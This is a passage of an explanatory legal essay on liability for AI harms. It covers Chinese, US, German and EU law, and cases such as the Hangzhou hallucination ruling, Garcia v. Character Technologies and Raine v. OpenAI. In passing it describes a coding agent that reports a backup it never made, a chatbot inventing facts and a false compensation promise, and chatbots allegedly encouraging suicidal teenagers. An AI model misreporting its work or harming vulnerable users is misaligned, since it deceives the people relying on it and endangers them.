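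The SPC attached no weights to the factors, and it is unclear whether some of them count for or against the company. High autonomy, for example, might excuse a company because it has less control over each step the system takes, or count against it because it chose to release a system that acts without supervision. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the Opinions but finds the standard for fault still not workable enough. That seems right, because a lawyer could turn provision 7, on notices from victims, into an instruction to engineers, but could not do the same with provision 3.

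Provisions 1 to 7 do not mention AI agents, and neither does the SPC's own summary of all 24 provisions. A judge hearing a case about an agent that deleted a customer's files would have to rely on the general factors, especially autonomy and preventive measures.

### How a notice creates fault

The notice rule in provision 7 fits the idea of fault well. A provider may not know that its model is calling a particular teacher a thief until it receives a notice, but if it does nothing after that, it has chosen not to act. Lv notes that a provider that responds promptly can avoid paying compensation.

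The SPC adapted Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform rule under which a victim normally gives the web address of the post. Sun points out that a chatbot's answer has no address and may not exist until someone asks the question, so the victim no longer has to supply a link.

The judges on the SPC's judicial committee thought a provider could not simply wait for complaints. Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”*, reports their view as roughly "Companies can't just profit without taking responsibility." They would not rule out applying Article 1197, which makes a platform liable without any notice if it knew or should have known of an infringement. Chinese lawyers call this the red flag rule because it applies when the infringement is obvious. But Article 1197 deals with users who infringe someone's rights through a platform, so it fits a user who makes fake nude images of a classmate much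 better than a model that invents a crime unprompted. The SPC left the rule out of the Opinions, so lower courts will have to decide how broadly to apply it.

Notice can stop a falsehood from spreading further, but it comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

### The Hangzhou hallucination case

The Hangzhou Internet Court had applied the ordinary fault standard to a chatbot months before the SPC Opinions. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) describes the case as China's first tort case over an AI hallucination, a false statement that a model generates as if it were true.

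On 29 June 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong. After the user pasted in information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the company there for 9,999 yuan.

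The court first held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person under Chinese law, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as anyone's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate its own intentions, and nothing suggested that it had agreed to be bound by whatever the chatbot generated. The court also thought that neither social convention nor business practice would lead a reasonable person to rely on such a promise.

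The user's other argument was that the false answer was a tort. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, partly because it had no specific purpose against which anyone could test its quality. The company also had limited ability to predict or control the answers, and the court thought strict liability might hold back the industry. It therefore applied Article 1165(1). The user claimed to have missed a chance to apply and to have spent money checking facts. This was a purely financial loss, without injury to a person or property, so the court would not treat the loss itself as a sign of unlawful conduct. It asked instead whether the company had broken a duty of care, and it set out three duties for providers:

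- Prevent content that the law prohibits. This duty is strict. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua, comments that a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates such content.
- Warn users prominently that answers may be wrong. Where an important interest is at stake, the provider must also give a direct warning at that moment.
- Take the technical measures that are common in the industry to make answers more accurate. This requires reasonable effort, not perfect accuracy.

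The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The court found that these measures were enough care. It added that the user had offered no evidence of a loss, and that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply.

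The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, and neither side appealed.

The result was easy to reach because a user who could not prove a loss would have failed under almost any rule. The duties are more interesting, and the duty to warn could be hard to apply. Applying to university is arguably important enough to require a specific warning, but Song and Wu mention only general ones. The judgment does not bind other courts, but its instructions are clear, and Liang already advises providers to keep dated records of their warnings and other safeguards.

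Jiang mentions another hallucination case, in which a court held the provider liable for an invented criminal charge. That outcome is compatible with the other provider's win, since a false accusation directly damages a person's reputation.

An American court reasoned similarly in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Georgia judge considered OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its warnings to users, and noted that Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done.

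### The Learned Hand test

American judges have a more explicit way to think about how much care is enough. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, asked whether the owner should have kept someone on board, and expressed the answer in algebra. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

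*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a safeguard and the harm it avoids on average. Suppose an AI company can buy a safeguard for $5 million that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $20 million (2% of $1 billion) to $5 million. The safeguard avoids $15 million of expected harm at a cost of $5 million, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

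By the same reasoning, a company may decline to spend another $8 million to remove the last 0.5% of risk, because the expected harm is only $5 million. If the accident then happens, victims who rely on negligence get nothing, since the company took reasonable care.

Breach is only one of the four elements, and a careless company could still win on causation. Courts usually require the plaintiff to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. In the example, the safeguard would have prevented three out of four such accidents, so a victim can argue that it would probably have prevented this one. Suppose instead that the safeguard cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.2%. Leaving it out is still negligent, because it would avoid $8 million of expected harm for $5 million. But it would have prevented only two out of five accidents, so the victim would struggle to show that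 it would probably have prevented this one.

### When nobody can estimate the chances

Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI agent breaking into a power company's control network. The table varies only the estimate of the initial risk. It keeps the cost of the safeguard at $5 million, the possible harm at $1 billion and the reduction in risk at three quarters.

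| Chance of harm without the safeguard | Chance with it | Expected harm avoided | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $150 million | Yes |
| 2% | 0.5% | $15 million | Yes |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | $1.5 million | No |

Experts could disagree this much in good faith about a new model, and the side with the more persuasive expert would win. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so a judge who insisted on reliable numbers would usually rule for the company.

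Hand acknowledged the problem in *Moisan v. Loft* (1949), where he wrote that the burden of precautions is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can ever measure, and that often even it can't be measured. American judges rarely give juries the formula. They ask jurors to decide whether the defendant acted as a reasonable company would have, and jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions without putting figures on them.

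A company can also often reduce its ignorance. If the 2% and 0.2% estimates seem equally likely before release, installing the safeguard anyway avoids $8.25 million of expected harm on average, for a net gain of $3.25 million. If a $1 million test would reveal which estimate is right, the company would buy the safeguard only if the risk was high, and the average net gain after paying for the test would rise to $4 million. The test is therefore worth the money on these figures, and a company that neither ran it nor installed the safeguard would have a poor excuse. The calculation still requires someone to judge how likely each estimate is, so it helps less with a type of failure that nobody has seen before.

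Outside warnings can also make a harm foreseeable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that in October the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because the chatbot did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A plaintiff whose child later came to harm could cite the rating as evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem. The rating would serve much the same purpose as a notice under the SPC Opinions, though no US rule gives it automatic effect.

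US negligence law usually requires that a company could have foreseen the general type of harm, not the exact chain of events. In *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Zhou Guangquan proposes a related standard for Chinese criminal law. Under this proposal, a developer's vague unease about AI should not be enough for a conviction, but prosecutors should not have to prove that the developer foresaw a concrete accident either. Courts should mainly consider whether the developer had a reasonable and systematic plan to control risk, given the technology of the time. A civil court could apply the same test without knowing whether the risk was 2% or 0.2%.

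### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Judges who lack numbers often look at what other companies do. Hand explained the limits of this approach in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, a storm sank two of the coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, with which the captains could have heard the weather forecasts and sought shelter. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, so the defendants could say that they had followed common practice.

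Hand rejected this defence. He wrote that common practice is often reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. Radios were cheap and the forecasts useful. He held that courts decide what care requires, even if an entire industry has neglected it.

An AI company can still use custom as evidence. A jury may reasonably think that a precaution no competitor takes is too expensive or does not work, and a company that does less than its competitors will have trouble explaining why. But custom does not settle the matter either way. Suppose that no developer checks its coding agents' reports against the agents' activity logs, although the check costs little. An agent reports a backup it never made, and a customer loses years of records. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could find that the whole industry had been careless.

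The Hangzhou court was more lenient on this point because it required only accuracy measures that are common in the industry. Provision 3 of the SPC Opinions lets later judges demand more, since what is technically possible may go well beyond what companies usually do.

### Safety frameworks and the White House accord

Custom in the AI industry is unusually easy to find because companies publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each issued a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. A plaintiff could use such a framework as evidence that a precaution was feasible and that the company knew of the risk. A jury would probably expect an explanation if the company skipped its own test to meet a release date.

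The framework would not by itself set the level of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a shopper who slipped on a puddle relied on the store's own manuals. Indiana's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have let the jury treat those manuals as the legal standard, because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. If such documents set the standard, companies would have a reason to promise as little as possible. That concern applies strongly to AI, because much of what the public knows about safety practices comes from voluntary documents. California's SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

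President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes their shared commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

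If the six companies keep these promises, outside audits will soon be normal among the largest US developers. A plaintiff could then ask why another developer of similar models had none. A signatory that never hired an auditor would find that even harder to explain. Companies will also want to cite the accord as proof that they did what the government asked. Judges should be cautious about that defence, for the reason Hand gave: an audit that all six companies pass may still omit a cheap and important test. The minimum standards do not exist yet, so nobody can assess them.

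Voluntary promises also become custom only if companies keep them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, says that large AI companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. That figure weakens any claim that the commitments describe normal practice in the industry. Instead of relying on voluntary promises, the group wants Congress to pass a statutory duty of care towards children, with mandatory safety evaluations and published results.

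### Fault in German law

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive left fault-based claims in the EU to national laws, which differ. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, for example, a person who unlawfully injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right, whether intentionally or negligently, must pay for the damage. This list does not cover purely financial loss, so the Hangzhou user would probably have lost under section 823(1) too.

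Section 276 defines negligence as a failure to take the care required (*erforderlich*) in ordinary dealings. Because the test is required care rather than customary care, German courts do not excuse careless practices just because they are common in an industry. They also expect anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions to protect others. For the company behind the health chatbot, these might include testing the chatbot's advice on doses before release and watching for errors afterwards.

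The patient would normally have to prove that the company failed to do this. German courts have eased that burden for people suing manufacturers. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a farmer whose hens had died of fowl pest after a vet vaccinated them against it. The vaccine contained live virus. The farmer could show that the vaccine was defective and had killed the hens, but could not know what had gone wrong in the laboratory. The court held that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault, because only the manufacturer could explain its own production process.

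A chatbot user knows just as little about how a developer trained and tested its model, so the argument also applies well to chatbots. The user would still have to show that there was a defect and that it caused the injury, which is much harder with a chatbot's answer than with a contaminated vaccine.

### For and against fault liability

The first argument for requiring fault is fairness to careful developers. A company that tests thoroughly, warns its users and fixes errors quickly should not pay the same as one that does none of this. In comments included in Song and Wu's report, Xiao Wan, a judge of the Hangzhou Internet Court, argues that nobody yet knows what good practice for generative AI looks like, and that deciding fault case by case lets courts raise the standard as the technology improves. Xiao also fears that strict liability at this early stage would have a chilling effect.

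The economist Steven Shavell identified a weakness in this position in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how widely to use a risky product. In the earlier example, the safeguard left $5 million of expected harm. If releasing the model would earn the company $3 million after the cost of the safeguard, the company would release it under fault liability, even though the expected harm exceeds the profit. Under strict liability it would probably hold the model back. Defenders of fault can reply that AI systems also bring benefits that their makers do not capture, such as a correct diagnosis for someone who cannot afford a doctor, and that strict liability might keep useful models off the market. That reply is fair for an ordinary chatbot but weaker for a model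 that could cause a disaster, because the uncompensated harm may be very large.

The more practical objection is that victims cannot see the developer's internal records, which would show any carelessness. Without those records, the right to compensation may be worth little. Discovery in the United States and the evidence rules in the SPC Opinions help, but only after the victim has sued. American judges can sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The inference works only for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, and chatbots make mistakes even when their developers are careful.

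Presumed fault, which the German court used for the vaccine, answers this objection better. It spares a careful developer from liability if it can document its care, and it gives every developer a reason to keep good records. A company might still win by producing a thick file of tests that a judge cannot properly evaluate, so courts would need independent experts. China's judges cannot presume fault for chatbots in general, because the Civil Code requires a statute before they may do so. If the legislature takes up the AI law its planners have promised, a presumption of fault for high-risk uses would be a sensible addition.

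## When an AI system counts as a defective product

Under product liability law, a victim must show that a defective product caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts have applied the concepts of product and defect to lawnmowers and medicines for decades. These concepts fit chatbots less well because chatbots mostly do harm through words.

### Product, design defect and failure to warn

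The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of US law that many state courts follow, defines a product as tangible property that someone distributes commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if companies distribute them in much the same way. Services do not count, and information usually does not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the ideas in the book were not a product.

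The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *VI v. KRONE* (2021). A newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose resembles the mushroom guide in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), where a US appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product under strict liability law. But the chatbot's developer also built software that composes the advice, stores information about the user and prompts them to send another message, which a book does not do. Much of the American litigation is about whether to treat a chatbot as a publication or as a machine.

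A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. A manufacturing defect, such as one cracked brake hose, affects only some copies and rarely matters for software. Failure to warn means the product came without adequate warnings of a risk the company knew about or could have discovered. A plaintiff making this claim must normally also show that an adequate warning would have changed what happened.

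### Two tests for a chatbot that keeps a suicidal user talking

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and courts usually compare it with a safer design the company could have chosen. Florida relies mainly on consumer expectations. California has let plaintiffs use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

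Suppose a 16-year-old starts using a chatbot for homework and after a few weeks tells it they want to die. The chatbot replies warmly and mentions a hotline once. Whenever the teenager tries to leave, the chatbot asks another question, and the conversation runs until 4 a.m.

A parent who set up a homework account would hardly expect the chatbot to press a suicidal child to stay. The company would reply that ordinary people have no settled idea of how safely a chatbot should handle a suicidal user. It could cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The family probably has the better argument, because jurors can judge that behavior without engineering knowledge. They would need experts if the family instead claimed that the model had missed a disguised hint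 that the child was suicidal.

The result of the risk-utility test depends heavily on which alternative design the family proposes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Per million users, it would reach 1,350 people in danger and interrupt 9,985 others, or about seven false alarms for each correct one.

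If the chatbot responds by showing a hotline number and no longer urging the user to stay, false alarms do very little harm, and a jury could easily find a design without a detector defective. If it calls the police, nearly 10,000 mistaken visits would be a serious harm. Ending the conversation is also risky, because some people have nobody else to talk to at that hour. The family therefore has the strongest case if it proposes a modest alternative design, such as one that shows the hotline number and stops urging the user to stay.

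This comparison resembles the Learned Hand test for negligence, but the jury judges the chatbot rather than the developer's care. California also shifts the burden of proof. Once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

On failure to warn, a general notice that answers may be wrong would not tell parents that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. A parent who had known this might have set a time limit.

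### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway largely denied the defendants' motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports.

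Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages. This approach lets a court treat the same system as a product for one claim and as expression for another.

Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Futurism. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had helped develop the technology, the Free Speech Center reports.

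*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that the decision will encourage more suits but warns that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's view that it was a product.

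### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and helped him plan his suicide. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case, they are suing for wrongful death and unfair competition, and they argue under both strict liability and negligence that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings.

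The complaint also proposes a safer design. It alleges that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, redirect users and flag messages for human review, and that the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). This is a good argument that the design is feasible, since a company can hardly call a safeguard impractical if it already uses it elsewhere in the product, although a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a suicidal remark presented as fiction.

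OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both design tests weaken the misuse defence because they include foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that teenagers will ignore terms of use.

By then OpenAI was facing more suits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. In early February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 such cases, so that one judge would handle the preparation for trial. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he recommended coordinating them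 in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Shamblin* among them.

In the joint proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination is an administrative step, and Murphy did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or has a defect. It is still possible that the case "will rewrite AI laws", as the same outlet's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts.

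Whether an AI system counts as a defective product was still an open question at the start of December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families, including one from Lebanon, as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No trial date appears to be public.

Some related cases are in federal court, and several were filed by people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He decided only that the case could run alongside the state ones and did not rule on who was to blame. Later that month, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits. They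 allege that OpenAI gave the shooter a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT and failed to report her after her account was flagged (Michigan Public, 2026).

In a similar suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence works better against a negligence claim than against a defective design claim, which does not depend on what OpenAI knew about one user.

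### Section 230

An American technology company has two main defences that a lawnmower manufacturer lacks. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook.

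A chatbot's answer is different because the company's own system composes it. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, which seems to describe a chatbot developer. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected, but the Court did not decide the point. Developers can argue that the user's prompt and other people's writing in the training data shaped the answer. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that quotes a web page and links to it, but much weaker for one that writes its own replies in a conversation with a teenager.

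Courts have said very little about whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words. Character.AI did not rely on the statute when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, so she had no reason to rule on it. OpenAI listed it among its defences in *Raine*, so the coordinated proceeding may produce one of the first serious rulings. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

### The social media verdicts of March 2026

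Even when Section 230 applies, it protects a company only from claims over other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men had died in a car that went faster than 100 miles per hour, and the parents alleged that the filter encouraged such driving. The federal appeals court in San Francisco let the case proceed because Snap could have made its product safer without editing anyone's messages.

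Plaintiffs used the same approach against social media companies in Los Angeles. A young woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers concentrated on features the companies had designed, such as autoplay, endless feeds and notifications. The court told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the posts and videos she had seen. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

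Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023, partly because the platforms did not resemble ordinary goods, but she let the negligence claims continue. The jury therefore did not find that Instagram was a defective product. The case shows that a claim about design can get around Section 230 even if a court declines to call the service a product.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer law in a child safety case. In August Meta settled with state attorneys general, and two months later eight states sued OpenAI over similar alleged conduct, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). More test trials against social media companies are coming in California, where the two sides have been arguing over what evidence jurors may hear (Law360, *Social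 Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on a social media platform. Meta can switch off autoplay without changing any videos. A chatbot developer can likewise add an age check or a time limit without changing the model's answers. But if the alleged flaw is that the answers are too agreeable, the developer can fix it only by changing those answers.

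### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the state, including from court-awarded damages. American judges have used it for decades to dismiss suits blaming songs, films and video games for suicides or killings. Character.AI argued that a chatbot's conversation deserved the same protection.

Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) She left part of the defence open by allowing the company to rely on its users' own right to receive speech.

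Free speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE, which litigates free speech cases, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the decision "misses the mark". They have a point, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain Kant receives ideas much as they would from a book. A government that banned such answers because it disliked them would be censoring what people read. FIRE also notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement then ended the case.

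Even a holding that the output is speech might not have protected Character.AI from liability. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her suicidal boyfriend by text and telephone to kill himself. She had used only words, and the court held that the First Amendment did not protect them. A civil claim against a chatbot company is different because nobody at the company chose the words. Still, the case suggests that courts will consider how the words affected a vulnerable person as well as whether they were speech. Claims about missing age checks are safer for plaintiffs because they do not concern the chatbot's words.

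### *Benavides v. Tesla* and China's rule on autonomous vehicles

Car cases don't raise the argument over products and speech, so they show more clearly how a court handles a system that shares control with a person. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

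The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, did too little to make them pay attention, and gave them too much confidence in it. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system's control of speed by pressing the accelerator. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for defective design and failure to warn. It assigned one third of the responsibility to Tesla and two thirds to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

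A human mistake did not excuse the manufacturer, because the jury could conclude that the design invited the mistake. That reasoning would help plaintiffs in the chatbot cases, where the defendant blames the user. It would also help a customer who approves an AI agent's dangerous step after the agent has asked for approval a hundred times that day.

The SPC Opinions' provision on vehicles also covers both autonomous cars and cars with driver assistance, including accidents caused by both a vehicle defect and a driver's fault, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). China's Civil Code already makes a manufacturer strictly liable for a defect. It also generally divides liability by degree of responsibility when separate wrongs combine to cause the same harm. A Chinese court could therefore divide the loss much as the Miami jury did, though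 probably without $200 million in punitive damages.

Chinese courts are strict with the driver as well. In one of its guiding cases of February 2026, the SPC held responsible a driver who had turned on an assistance system and left the driver's seat (Caixin, *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*, 2026). That was a criminal case, and a driver's conviction does not rule out a civil claim against the manufacturer. If a car has no driver, a court cannot assign part of the blame to one, as happened with McGee, who bore two thirds of it.

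### Software, updates and learning under the EU directive

The EU has settled by statute whether software counts as a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The original text covered products released after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covers only those released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. In May 2026 the EU corrected the new directive's date to 8 December.

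Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. An app that costs nothing but collects personal data for advertising is not exempt.

The directive excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books. A developer could therefore cite the horseradish case and argue that a chatbot's advice on doses is only information. But the exclusion is probably better read as covering content that someone has written and stored, not advice that a chatbot produces by running. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, support this reading by describing software as able to cause damage "through its execution", though only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

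A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the consumer-expectation test, but judges ask what the public at large may expect, and they must consider foreseeable use, including the predictable behaviour of children. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a chatbot company could not escape liability for the conversation at four in the morning by warning users that it might happen.

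The rules on learning and updates suit AI better than the old law did. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A cloud chatbot, unlike a car that has left the factory, stays under its developer's control for as long as the developer can change it.

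The law can treat an updated product as a new one if the update changes its performance or purpose in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. An AI system's continuous learning can have the same effect. A chatbot released in 2025 starts under the old rules, but it could come under the new ones if its developer later connects it to a much more capable model that can make payments. Developers will probably dispute which upgrades are large enough to count as creating a new product.

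According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". But the directive also has a development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This defence should usually fail for the health chatbot, because such models are known to invent facts, even if nobody can predict which ones. It might succeed for a type of failure that no researcher had ever seen. The result would also depend on the country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

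### Which losses the directive compensates

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies the rules to losses that an AI system might cause.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A user's death or physical injury | Yes |
| Depression that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
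| Client files deleted from that laptop | No |
| Savings lost on a chatbot's investment tip | No |
| A leak of private messages | No |
| A job refused because of a discriminatory ranking | No |
| Any loss suffered by a company | No |

Oddly, the directive covers a laptop that its owner uses partly for work, but not data used partly for work. The drafters excluded such data to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. A freelance translator whose AI agent wipes both private and professional folders could claim for the holiday photos but not for a year of translations.

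The directive improves the victim's position within these categories. It removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, and bars member states from capping total compensation. It also makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law.

Many of the AI disputes that courts have heard fall outside the directive. The voice actor in Beijing, the woman whom SCHUFA scored and the Hangzhou student who was given wrong information about a campus would not have received compensation under it. Such claimants have to rely on data protection law, contract or fault liability.

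### Which countries have transposed it

Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, that had written the directive into national law. Another twelve had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill in parliament.

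If a country is late in adopting the new directive into national law, victims there are in a weak position, because settled EU law does not let a person rely on a directive directly against a private company. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing Product Liability Act of 1988 in line with the directive as far as the Act's wording allows. A victim who loses because of the delay might be able to sue the state instead, but that is a slow way to recover a small loss.

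### An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test

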